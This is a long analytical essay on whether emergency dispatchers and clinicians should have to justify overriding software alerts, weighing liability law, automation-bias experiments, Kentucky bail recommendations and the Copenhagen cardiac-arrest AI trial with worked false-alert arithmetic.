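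If Adam Hart had obeyed the charge nurse in Nevada and the fluid had filled the patient's lungs, the Association's principle would have made the hospital liable, because its protocol had taken the decision away from him. Seattle's fire department says it doesn't penalize dispatchers who ignore prompts, so there is officially no mandate, and the principle would not relieve a dispatcher of liability for following a bad prompt.

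It can be hard to tell whether an employer has mandated anything. One union representative claims that Kaiser advice nurses get a slightly lower monthly score for departing from the software, and if so, it isn't clear whether that amounts to a mandate. The policy has no legal force, and the Association has an interest in sparing doctors from liability. Doctors who own practices may see liability differently, because they choose the software their staff use. That may be one reason California's medical association opposed AB 2575.

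### Whether operators would stop checking

Opponents of the California bill predicted that it would make staff careless. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), a coalition letter of 18 August, said that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override software and would expose a hospital to liability if it responded to an error with discipline or peer review. David Simon, a vice president of the association, told Capitol Weekly that a clinician whose override harmed a patient would be insulated from "remedial actions". Ortega replied that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care.

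The law can separate compensating a patient from disciplining a worker, which this objection treats as the same thing. Compensation depends on whether someone's product or service caused the injury, and it makes sense to collect it from an organisation with insurance and some control over the risk. Discipline depends on whether the worker behaved acceptably, which an employer or licensing board can judge even if the patient came to no harm. Denmark's no-fault scheme already keeps the two fairly separate, because a different agency hears complaints about the professionals involved.

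Moving the cost of compensation would probably change an employed nurse's incentives very little, because her employer or its insurer normally pays already. She has other reasons to check an alert, including keeping her job and licence and concern for the patient. The effect could be larger for a doctor in private practice, whose insurance premiums may rise after a claim.

The hospitals' complaint is stronger against the part of AB 2575 that limited discipline, which raised the same problem of careless overrides as the federal bill. The final text did more to address this problem because it expressly kept the duty to exercise independent judgment. A nurse who dismissed alerts unread or followed every alert blindly would have breached that duty. A legislature could avoid the problem by passing the liability clause without the employment clause, though unions would be unlikely to welcome that.

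A better reason for caution is the effect on makers. Suppose the maker of the cardiac arrest software becomes liable for every arrest that it misses. It can protect itself by making the software more sensitive. In the invented example, it might then flag all 10 of the arrests in 1,000 calls, but also 15% of the other 990 calls:

positive predictive value = 10 ÷ (10 + 149) ≈ 6%

The maker's system now catches one more cardiac arrest, and dispatchers get about 100 more false alerts. Hardly anyone will sue over a false alert, because each one takes only a few seconds. But dispatchers who get so many may start ignoring the alerts, and the maker will not pay for that either.

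An employer can see the whole cost of false alerts, since it pays for the time that staff spend on them. Its contract with the software's maker could set a minimum positive predictive value, measured on the employer's own calls, and let the employer withhold payment if the software falls below it. The employer would have to find out which alerts were false and have enough bargaining power to make the maker agree.

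## Whether a duty to explain makes operators defer

Supporters of recorded reasons expect a duty to explain overrides to make operators think harder before rejecting an alert, while the nurses' unions expect it to make them defer to the alert. Experiments can test whether the duty makes operators take more care over every alert or comply more often whether the alert is right or wrong. In either case, explaining overrides takes time.

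An outside observer may be unable to tell whether operators are taking more care or complying more. In the invented centre, the software produces 9 correct and about 50 false cardiac arrest alerts in 1,000 calls. Suppose that without a duty to explain, its dispatchers follow 6 of the correct alerts and 10 of the false ones. The table shows two possible effects of requiring them to explain each override.

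| | Correct alerts followed (of 9) | False alerts followed (of 50) | Alerts overridden (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 6 | 10 | 43 |
| Duty that increases care | 8 | 5 | 46 |
| Duty that increases compliance | 8 | 30 | 21 |

The dispatchers catch two more cardiac arrests whether a duty makes them more careful or more compliant. Extra care slightly raises the number of alerts they override, while extra compliance halves it and sends crews to 20 more people who don't need them. Researchers can tell care from compliance only if some of the advice in their study is wrong and they know which. Most experiments on compulsory justification don't meet that condition because they were done in prescribing, where the advice was nearly always sound.

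### Written justifications for antibiotics

The closest medical experiment tested ways to discourage doctors from prescribing antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics don't help. Daniella Meeker and colleagues randomised 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles to different approaches, and published the trial in JAMA in 2016. In some practices, a doctor who ordered an antibiotic against the guidelines had to type a justification, which colleagues could read in the patient's record. If the doctor left this blank, the record showed that no justification was given. Doctors who cancelled the order didn't have to give one.

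Over 18 months, prescribing in these practices fell from 23.2% of such visits to 5.2%. It also fell in the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, perhaps because every doctor had taken a short course on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching. The researchers estimated that the justification box cut prescribing by 7 percentage points more than the fall in the control practices (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1).

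An earlier pilot of the same box found no significant effect. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that the prescribing rate for these infections fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across the whole pilot, and that none of the methods made a significant difference to it. But the pilot is weak evidence against the box. A systematic review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, gives the box's odds ratio as 0.98 with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 2.29, so the box could have more than halved the odds of a prescription or more than doubled them. According to the review, the later trial used the same methods with more statistical power.

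The 2016 trial is good evidence that having to write a reason changes what doctors do, but it doesn't show whether they thought harder or just wanted to avoid filling in the box. After the researchers removed the requirement, prescribing in the justification practices rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while in the control practices it kept falling, from 14.2% to 11.8%. If writing reasons had taught doctors to judge these infections better, more of the improvement would probably have lasted. Writing a reason may not have been necessary either, since prescribing fell from 19.9% to 3.7% in practices where doctors instead received emails comparing their rates with those of their best-performing colleagues.

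The result does not apply well to alerts that are usually false. Meeker and colleagues counted only visits for which guidelines advised against antibiotics, so pressure to comply nearly always pushed clinicians towards the right decision. At the invented dispatch centre, the same pressure would mostly lead operators to agree with false alerts.

Following an alert also takes more effort in some settings than in others. A doctor who drops an antibiotic order saves herself work, but a dispatcher who follows a cardiac arrest alert has to coach a caller through several minutes of chest compressions, and avoiding a text box might not be worth that to her. Agreeing with Seattle's nurse-line prompts would avoid the box and probably end the call sooner, so a duty to explain overrides would be more likely to increase deference there.

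### Alerts that are hard to dismiss

Another group of experiments made alerts physically awkward to override. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert for orders combining the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which are dangerous together. The alert, which Penn Medicine describes as a "nearly hard stop", blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomised 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to this alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

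The clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of the near-blocking alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% (20 of 148) in the control group. But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, the delays lasted up to three days. None of the four came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the alert was so obviously effective that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

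At the control group's rate, the clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the alert produced roughly 85 extra dropped orders, with one known delay for every 21 of them. The trial counted a clinician as responding well if she did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, so a doctor who gave up on a drug that her patient urgently needed would normally have met that test. The delays also show that a duty of this kind can cause delays much longer than the seconds spent on a form, because a clinician who finds the override too troublesome may leave the patient without treatment until somebody notices.

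Just having to respond seems to have much less effect. A companion trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), tested an alert about prescribing warfarin with painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians in one group had to respond to the alert, while those in the other saw an ordinary commercial warning that they could ignore. The first group dropped the second drug after 25% of alerts and the other group after 28%, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison with the near-blocking alert isn't exact, because doctors may consider the painkillers less dangerous than the antibiotic. Still, it suggests that the alert in the first trial changed prescribing because it was inconvenient, not because it demanded an answer.

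A hospital can make overriding an alert inconvenient without asking for reasons. Doctors at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan needed a password to override certain drug alerts, as Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) describe in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. Entering a password takes effort but leaves no record of why the doctor went ahead. If a duty to give reasons works mostly because typing them takes effort, what an employer presents as accountability would mostly be compliance with the alerts.

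*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts, and almost all reported better prescribing. But besides Strom's trial, the review singles out a hospital where surgical infections rose after an alert encouraged surgeons to shorten the course of preventive antibiotics in heart operations. The rule behind such an alert may be right for most patients, but doctors who follow it more often will also follow it for patients it doesn't suit.

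### Accountability in simulated cockpits

Psychologists studying pilots have come closest to distinguishing careful judgment from compliance, because their experiments deliberately included wrong advice. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a study of 80 students who flew a simple simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid made six recommendations that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

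The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its directives were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that relying on a system is different from trusting it, since people may also rely on it to save time, reduce their workload or avoid risk. They were writing about chatbots, but the point also applies to an operator who must give a reason for overriding an alert. She may think an alert is probably false and follow it anyway because that is less trouble.

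The aid also failed to announce six events that were visible on the students' instruments. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. A duty triggered by alerts would not address this kind of error, because there is no alert to override. A dispatcher who relies on the software may miss a cardiac arrest that it didn't flag, and her record would look normal.

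In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found lower rates of automation bias among students whom they held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites this experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance, but says there is "surprisingly little research" on accountability in settings with advanced technology.

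This experiment is the best evidence that answering for one's decisions can increase care. The students had to answer for everything they did, including following the aid, which is presumably what made them suspicious of wrong advice. A rule that requires reasons only for overrides leaves that part out. The experiment therefore supports a duty to explain both following and overriding an alert, but offers little support for a duty to explain overrides alone.

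This effect may not carry over to professionals, however. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a similar test in a flight simulator, and holding them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. That comparison is weak, because the researchers made it after the fact and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots already answer to an airline and a licensing authority, so an experimenter's questions probably added little. Nurses are in much the same position, and dispatchers are too, to a lesser degree.

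### Judging the process or the result

What operators expect to be judged on may matter more than whether they have to explain themselves. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people weigh evidence more evenly when they expect to answer for how they reached a decision than when they expect to answer for its outcome. They also found that people who know their audience's view in advance tend to adopt it. Operators can easily guess that an employer that has paid for alert software wants its alerts followed, which may lead them to defer.

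A little arithmetic shows how being judged on results can encourage deference. Suppose a dispatcher thinks there is a probability p that an alert is correct. Let M be the blame she would get for overriding a correct alert, and F the blame for following a false one. If she cared only about blame, she would follow the alert whenever

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the blame for overriding a correct alert (M) is 19 times the blame for following a false one (F), the operator follows any alert that she thinks has more than a 5% chance of being correct. For a suspected cardiac arrest, a threshold that low may also be good for patients. But blame may not match harm. A Seattle dispatcher who follows a wrong prompt may seriously harm the caller, yet F could still be small because she can say that the software recommended the transfer. Fear of how jurors would view an ignored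 alert could likewise raise M without any increase in the harm.

If her supervisor instead judges how she decided, she is blamed equally for following or overriding an alert without asking about the woman's breathing. Following the alert therefore doesn't protect her, and she has a reason to ask. Supervisors can use written reasons to judge either how dispatchers decide or how the call turned out. A supervisor who reads a random sample of reasons, including those for alerts that dispatchers followed, is judging how they decide. One who opens the file only after a death will probably judge the result, whatever the policy says.

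There is also respectable evidence for judging people on results. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, reported by Welton Chang and colleagues in 2017, forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their method. But the forecasters got a clear score on many questions, so they could learn from errors in either direction. Dispatchers seldom hear how a patient fared, and the cases they do hear about are mostly bad ones. Judging dispatchers on results might work at a centre that told them the outcome of every alert, including false ones.

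### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Outside medicine, the closest natural experiment on having to explain departures from software advice comes from Kentucky's courts. After an arrest, a judge decides, usually within minutes, whether the defendant has to post money to leave jail. Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the scale introduced in March 2011 ran from 0 to 24 points, with up to 5 rated low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high.

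In June 2011 a new law, HB 463, attached to the scores a recommendation that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias*, a discussion of the law in the Kentucky Law Journal, explains that judges could always override the recommendation but had to give a reason. They did not have to give a reason for following it.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the law to measure the effect of adding a recommendation to a risk score. Judges could see the scores both before and after June 2011, but only low-risk and moderate-risk cases gained a recommendation. Albright compared those cases with high-risk ones and found that decisions without money bail became 50% more common in the low-risk and moderate-risk cases after the change.

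The law also required judges to consider the scores, so some of that increase might have come from judges who had previously ignored them. To allow for this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jump in decisions at that boundary before the law suggested that judges had already been using the scores in about 80% of cases. After this adjustment, the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30–40% more common for defendants just below the high-risk line. Albright also examined people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, where judges learned nothing new from the score. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

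Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. In the inequality above, this reduces F, the blame for following advice that turns out badly, so the judge follows the recommendation more readily without having learned anything about the defendant.

The study doesn't separate the effect of the duty to give reasons from that of the recommendation, because the same law introduced both. Judges may have followed the recommendation to protect themselves from blame, to avoid giving a reason, or because it looked like official policy. Albright describes two other studies that suggest recommendations influence decisions by themselves. One found that American immigration officers released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release, although its predictions changed at the same time. The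 other found that when sentencing guidelines were miscalculated, the erroneously high or low recommendations changed the sentences judges gave. The second study is closer to the case of a disputed alert, because judges moved towards advice that was wrong.

Other accounts of Kentucky suggest a smaller or shorter-lived effect. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. But a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little to no effect on how many people the states locked up, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. Megan Stevenson, who studied the Kentucky law before Albright did, found that judges gradually returned to their old habits. These findings are compatible, because a decision against money bail doesn't always change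 who stays in jail, and an early effect can fade. If the requirement to give reasons played a part in the fading, judges may have discovered that a few stock words were enough to satisfy it.

The Kentucky evidence applies better to Seattle's nurse-line prompt than to a cardiac arrest alert, because the bail recommendation and the nurse-line prompt both favour the less cautious choice, and the mistake people notice comes from following them. Judges are also almost entirely immune from paying damages for their decisions, so any protection the recommendation gave them must have been for their reputations and, in Kentucky, their chances of re-election. The result is therefore relevant to American dispatchers, who are legally protected from many claims but still answer to their managers.

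On the other hand, a dispatcher has seconds to decide, not the minutes a judge can take. It is also very hard to tell which bail recommendations were wrong, because a defendant who stays in jail can't show that he would have returned to court. The study therefore measures compliance well but can't establish how much of it was deference to bad advice.

### Doctors and wrong AI advice

Doctors often follow wrong AI advice even when nobody asks them for reasons. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) give the clearest recent demonstration in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, published in PLOS Digital Health in July. They asked 105 doctors to treat 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as hardly sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The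 doctors learned the result immediately after each decision.

The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. They had evidence against the labels, because on average each doctor treated about 17 of the 30 "hardly sensitive" patients, and about 12 of those would have recovered, the same proportion as among the "highly sensitive" patients.

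In a second experiment with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the rest. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero. In the first experiment, neither the doctors' general attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought this one was affected how often they gave the drug, which suggests that hiring sceptics wouldn't solve the problem.

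Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the experiment's results to real wards. They recruited the doctors through an online survey platform, relied on them to state their profession truthfully, and showed them only the label and the outcome. A doctor on a ward would have the patient's history and might know whether anyone had tested the software. The experiment also studied learning over a series of cases, whereas a nurse responding to a sepsis alert has one patient to assess.

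Other studies with more realistic cases found a similar tendency. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested classification that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%, so experience protected them only partly. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues reported a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received chatbot advice with errors planted in three of six cases scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those whose advice was unaltered.

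None of these doctors had to give reasons, so the studies show how much deference and automation bias occur without a duty to explain, but not whether such a duty would reduce or worsen them. A duty to explain only overrides would apply to the few doctors who spotted a wrong label, not to those who accepted it. A duty to explain either decision might help, because a doctor who had to write down why she was withholding the drug from a "hardly sensitive" patient might check how earlier patients with that label had done. But she might also just repeat the label as her reason every time.

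A remedy that sounds sensible may not work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accept AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The intervention being tested helped in seven experiments, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so the review is weak evidence of how experienced professionals would respond.

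None of the experiments described here required operators to explain why they had overridden an AI alert. A dispatch centre could test this by randomly assigning dispatchers to give no reasons, reasons for overrides only, or reasons for every decision about an alert. It would then need to use hospital records to establish which alerts were correct, and count the correct and false ones separately.

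The length of the test would depend on the correct alerts, because they are rare. Each group would need about 500 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 67% to 75% in the share that dispatchers follow. At the invented rate of 9 per 1,000 calls, the three groups together would need roughly 167,000 calls, about as many as in the Copenhagen analysis. They would need more if dispatchers differ a lot from one another. False alerts are over five times as common, so a centre would find out much sooner whether its dispatchers had begun to follow more of those.

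## Whether following disputed alerts helps patients

A duty to explain overrides may lead dispatchers to follow alerts they disagree with. This helps patients only if the software is right often enough in those cases. The software's overall accuracy is a poor guide to that, because dispatchers would have acted on most of the correct alerts anyway. The best evidence comes from the randomised trial run at Copenhagen's dispatch centre from September 2018 to December 2019.

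### The Copenhagen trial

The centre serves 1.8 million people. About 70% of its dispatchers were nurses and the rest were paramedics, all with six weeks of training for the job. Corti's software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from what the caller and dispatcher had said so far. When the probability passed a set threshold, a random-number program determined whether the alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen or stayed hidden. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but those who heeded it were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

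Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues randomised 5,242 flagged calls in the trial reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. They then excluded 4,283 false alerts and about 300 other calls, such as repeat calls about the same patient, leaving 654 real arrests.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
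| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began compression instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Patient's circulation returned | 101 (31.8%) | 97 (28.9%) |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (P = 0.15), but the alerts may still have helped. A rough calculation from the counts puts their true effect anywhere between 2 percentage points worse and 7 points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of the size observed, the trial would have needed about 1,700 arrests in each group, which would have taken about seven years at the rate it collected them.

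The last row is the trial's closest measure of whether patients benefited, but the researchers listed it as a patient characteristic, not an outcome. They did not analyse survival because, Zicari explains, so few people survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital that a single centre would need years to detect a difference. The centre nevertheless put the software into routine use in autumn 2020.

### Why the dispatchers did no better

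Across all 1,110 arrests in the calls it processed, the software recognised 85.0% and the dispatchers 77.5%. The trial could not test whether alerts would close that gap, because it could include only arrests that the software had flagged. These were probably the more obvious ones, since dispatchers recognised 90.5% of them without help. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but the largest possible improvement was 9.5.

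The alerts also arrived only slightly before the dispatchers reached the same conclusion. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds later on average. Those whose alert was hidden recognised it 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared. Most dispatchers seem to have kept asking their own questions at their own pace.

That leaves 22 arrests that the dispatcher never recognised even though the alert was on the screen, and these are the calls in which following a disputed alert would have mattered. Blomberg and colleagues thought in hindsight that they should have given dispatchers more training. Zicari suggests that the way the centre introduced the software may also have mattered, because dispatchers might trust it less if they saw it as a way to expose their failures. If they did see it that way, making them justify each override could confirm their suspicion.

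The researchers also missed a chance to measure deference to false alerts. The software had randomised whether dispatchers saw each alert, including the false ones, so the researchers could have compared how often dispatchers sent a full cardiac arrest response when a false alert was shown and when it was hidden. A higher rate for the visible alerts would have shown that they led dispatchers to send unnecessary responses, but the published report gives only a combined figure.

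### The pilots in France and Italy

While the Copenhagen trial was running, Corti worked with the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) on pilots in the French Alps and Lombardy. Staff from both organisations wrote EENA's report, *Detecting Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Using Artificial Intelligence*, so Corti helped to assess its own software. According to the report, the software reduced undetected arrests by 5.5 percentage points in France and detected 3.9 percentage points more arrests than call-takers did in Italy.

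Both figures come from running the software on recorded calls and comparing its answers with the original call-takers' conclusions, so they don't show what happens when a dispatcher receives an alert. When the report came out, French operators were still training for a launch planned for early 2020, and the Italian service did not yet intend to change its dispatchers' routines. The French test set contained only 117 arrests, so the gain there amounts to about six patients. The Italian comparison relied on call-takers' notes, so a call-taker who recognised an arrest but didn't write it down may have been counted as missing it.

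Between 40% and 50% of the recordings involved an arrest, compared with fewer than 1% of calls in Copenhagen, so false alerts would be a bigger problem in practice than they appear here. In Italy, the software wrongly flagged 3.49% of the calls that were not arrests, and call-takers wrongly flagged 0.53%. In a service with 100,000 calls and 1,000 arrests, those rates would produce about 3,455 false alarms from the software and 525 from the call-takers. If the software decided every call, the service would catch about 39 more arrests, with about 75 extra false alarms for each additional arrest. This assumes that the Italian recordings without an arrest were typical calls, which the report does not establish.

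The high false-alarm rate was partly a choice. According to EENA's report, the developers aimed for the highest sensitivity possible with an "acceptable" rate of false alarms, but the report doesn't explain how they decided what was acceptable. Zicari's reviewers looked for but could not find a justification for the balance between sensitivity and false alarms in Copenhagen.

### What researchers have tested since

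Later studies have mostly repeated the comparison on recordings. *Race against time* (Byrsell, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the Karolinska Institute, tested a similar model on 851 Swedish cardiac arrest calls. The model recognised 86% of the arrests and the dispatchers 84%, with a median time to recognition of 72 seconds for the model and 94 seconds for the dispatchers. Every call was an arrest, so the study could not measure false alerts, and no dispatcher saw the model's output during a call.

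The thesis also describes what happened after Swedish centres trained their dispatchers and gave them a new decision-support system. Dispatchers then recognised 92% of the arrests that were recognisable from the call, up from 85%, and callers gave compressions under instruction in 75% of cases, up from 61%. But the median time to dispatch an ambulance rose from 88 to 110 seconds. The comparison was not randomised and does not separate the effect of the training from that of the new system. It still suggests that a centre can improve recognition by preparing its dispatchers better, without pressing them to follow warnings they don't believe.

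*Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Silva, Pretto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies published up to June 2025. Only three concerned recognising an arrest or activating the emergency response, and Blomberg's group wrote two of them. Research in 2026 has moved on to related problems. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a Norwegian model for detecting strokes, but again retrospectively. UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes an experiment that compared AI-generated resuscitation instructions with those dispatchers gave in 12 real calls. The experiment tested how well software can coach a caller, but not what a dispatcher should do with a disputed alert.

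The Copenhagen trial therefore still appears to be the only randomised trial of live cardiac arrest alerts, and it tested software from 2018. A current product may well produce fewer false alerts, but its maker should have to show this on live calls.

### How often a disputed alert is right

Suppose a dispatch service handles 100,000 calls, of which 1,000 are cardiac arrests. Its software flags 85% of the arrests and 2% of the other calls, rates close to those in Copenhagen. The dispatcher independently agrees with 80% of the correct alerts and 10% of the false ones.

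| | Correct | False | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 850 | 1,980 | 30% |
| Alerts the dispatcher agrees with | 680 | 198 | 77% |
| Disputed alerts | 170 | 1,782 | 8.7% |

An alert is right 30% of the time, but an alert that the dispatcher disputes is right only 8.7% of the time, because dispatchers have already identified most of the correct ones. The 30% figure is therefore the wrong one for an employer to quote when persuading staff to trust the software.

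Now suppose that without a duty to explain, dispatchers follow 20% of disputed alerts, and that the duty raises this to 50% whether the alerts are right or wrong. The experiments on compulsory justification make an increase plausible, though none of them tested AI alerts. The service then responds to 30% more of each kind:

extra arrests caught = 0.30 × 170 = 51

extra false responses = 0.30 × 1,782 ≈ 535

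Each extra arrest caught comes with about 10.5 extra false responses, whether the duty raised compliance by 5 percentage points or by 60. A stronger duty would increase both numbers, but it wouldn't change whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

The Copenhagen figures look worse. Dispatchers there would have caught 54 more arrests by following every alert. They missed 22 of these with the alert on the screen and 32 in calls where it stayed hidden. Catching all 54 would have meant sending 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each arrest. One reason the figures look worse is that Copenhagen's dispatchers recognised about 92% of the flagged arrests, compared with 80% in the example. At 92%, only 68 of the example's disputed alerts, or 3.7%, would be correct. Following disputed alerts therefore helps least in the centres with the best dispatchers, and a duty that suits an inexperienced team could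 do harm in an experienced one.

A duty that led dispatchers to check disputed alerts would result in fewer false responses for each arrest caught. In another invented example, dispatchers ask one more question after every disputed alert, and the answers clear 90% of the false alerts but also wrongly dismiss 20% of the real arrests. They would catch 136 arrests and send 178 false responses, or about 1.3 for each arrest. At ten seconds each, the 1,952 questions would take about five and a half hours.

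### What a false response costs

Let B be the benefit of responding to an arrest that the dispatcher would otherwise have missed, and C the cost of a false response. In the main example, the duty does more good than harm if

51 × B > 535 × C

or, roughly, if a false response costs less than a tenth of what a caught arrest is worth. The same duty can therefore be right for one ambulance service and wrong for another.

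Most people whose arrest is recognised die anyway, which limits the benefit. If acting on the alert raises a patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, which is a guess, the 51 extra arrests would yield about 2.6 extra survivors. The duty would then prevent more deaths than it caused unless more than about 1 in 210 false responses led to a death, for example by delaying an ambulance for somebody else.

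The true gain could be lower. In Byrsell's thesis, 10.8% of patients survived for 30 days when an ambulance was dispatched within 70 seconds, and 9.3% when dispatch took more than 100 seconds. If catching a missed arrest gained only that 1.5-point difference, the break-even chance would fall to about 1 in 700. But a missed arrest may also deprive the patient of compressions, which probably matter more than sending the ambulance sooner. Byrsell estimated that starting compressions within 90 seconds would have saved 73 more lives in the calls studied, compared with 10 from dispatching an ambulance within a minute. A more recent randomised trial found that training dispatchers, ambulance crews and potential bystanders did not improve survival, according to UA.News' *Training did not improve cardiac arrest survival*, which relays a STAT News report. The researchers thought that any effect might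 need more time to appear. Even so, the result suggests that better recognition may not save lives by itself.

Unneeded chest compressions seem to do little harm to the person who receives them. Williamson, Heng and colleagues (2024), in *Does delivering chest compressions to patients who are not in cardiac arrest*, reviewed five observational studies covering 1,031 people who received compressions but were not in cardiac arrest. Nine of them, fewer than 1%, had injuries or complications that might have come from the compressions, and another 24 had symptoms such as chest pain. No deaths were attributed to the compressions. At that rate, all 535 extra false responses would lead to about five such injuries or complications. Williamson and colleagues rate the evidence as very low certainty, partly because a broken rib can go unnoticed in someone who never goes to hospital.

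Sending a full response to someone who isn't in cardiac arrest isn't always a waste either. About 6% of the people in the review died in hospital of whatever had made them collapse, and in a study from Milwaukee more than half went to intensive care. Callers and dispatchers had thought these people were in cardiac arrest, so they may have been sicker than the average person whom software wrongly flags. In Copenhagen, though, dispatchers had already sent a full response to nearly two-thirds of the calls with a false alert, so following the alert would have required no extra resources for those calls.

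Most of the burden therefore falls on other patients. The 1,519 extra ambulances in Copenhagen would have amounted to about three a day, an increase of 2.7% in urgent dispatches. A service with spare crews could absorb this fairly easily. When no other ambulance is free, one of these dispatches could leave a stroke patient waiting, and a dispatcher coaching unnecessary compressions would be unavailable for the next call. Neither the trial nor Zicari's review measured the effect on other patients. To justify the duty, a service would need to find out how often its urgent calls already wait.

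### Alerts that advise a lower response

The calculation changes when the software recommends less care, as Seattle's nurse-line prompts do. Suppose the software suggests transferring 10,000 callers to a nurse, of whom 9,700 can safely speak to one and 300 need an ambulance. The dispatcher independently agrees with 80% of the correct prompts and 30% of the wrong ones. She therefore disputes 1,940 correct prompts and 210 wrong ones, so the software is right in 90% of the disputes.

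If a duty to explain overrides again raises compliance with disputed prompts from 20% to 50%, the service saves 582 ambulances but sends 63 people who need an ambulance to a nurse, which is about nine ambulances saved for every emergency diverted. In the cardiac arrest example, the service used between ten and eleven ambulances for every emergency it caught. Someone who thinks reaching an emergency is worth eleven ambulances should therefore support the duty for cardiac arrest alerts and oppose it for nurse-line prompts, even though disputed nurse-line prompts are right about ten times as often as disputed cardiac arrest alerts.

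The comparison is rough, because few of the 63 diverted callers would be as ill as someone in cardiac arrest, and a nurse can still order an ambulance. For many of them the mistake would mean a delay. But the mistake is also harder to discover than a false cardiac arrest alert. When a dispatcher follows a false alert, the crew arrives within minutes and finds a patient with a pulse. The patient may reveal the mistake even sooner, because a conscious person would probably fight back against compressions, according to Zicari's slides. A caller wrongly sent to a nurse line has no such check, and Seattle stopped tracking the ambulances that the nurses ordered.

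A centre could instead require a reason for whichever choice gives the caller less care. Dispatchers would then explain overriding a cardiac arrest alert or following a nurse-line prompt. This would discourage the more dangerous mistake in both cases, but it would create far more paperwork for nurse-line transfers. In the example, dispatchers who followed 20% of disputed prompts would have to explain about 8,300 transfers, compared with about 1,700 overrides. Some might keep callers in the ambulance queue to avoid the form, and the service would lose part of the nurse line's benefit.

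More treatment is not always safer, as Adam Hart's objection to the fluids shows. An employer deciding which choices staff must explain would have to consider which mistake does more harm and how quickly anyone would notice it.

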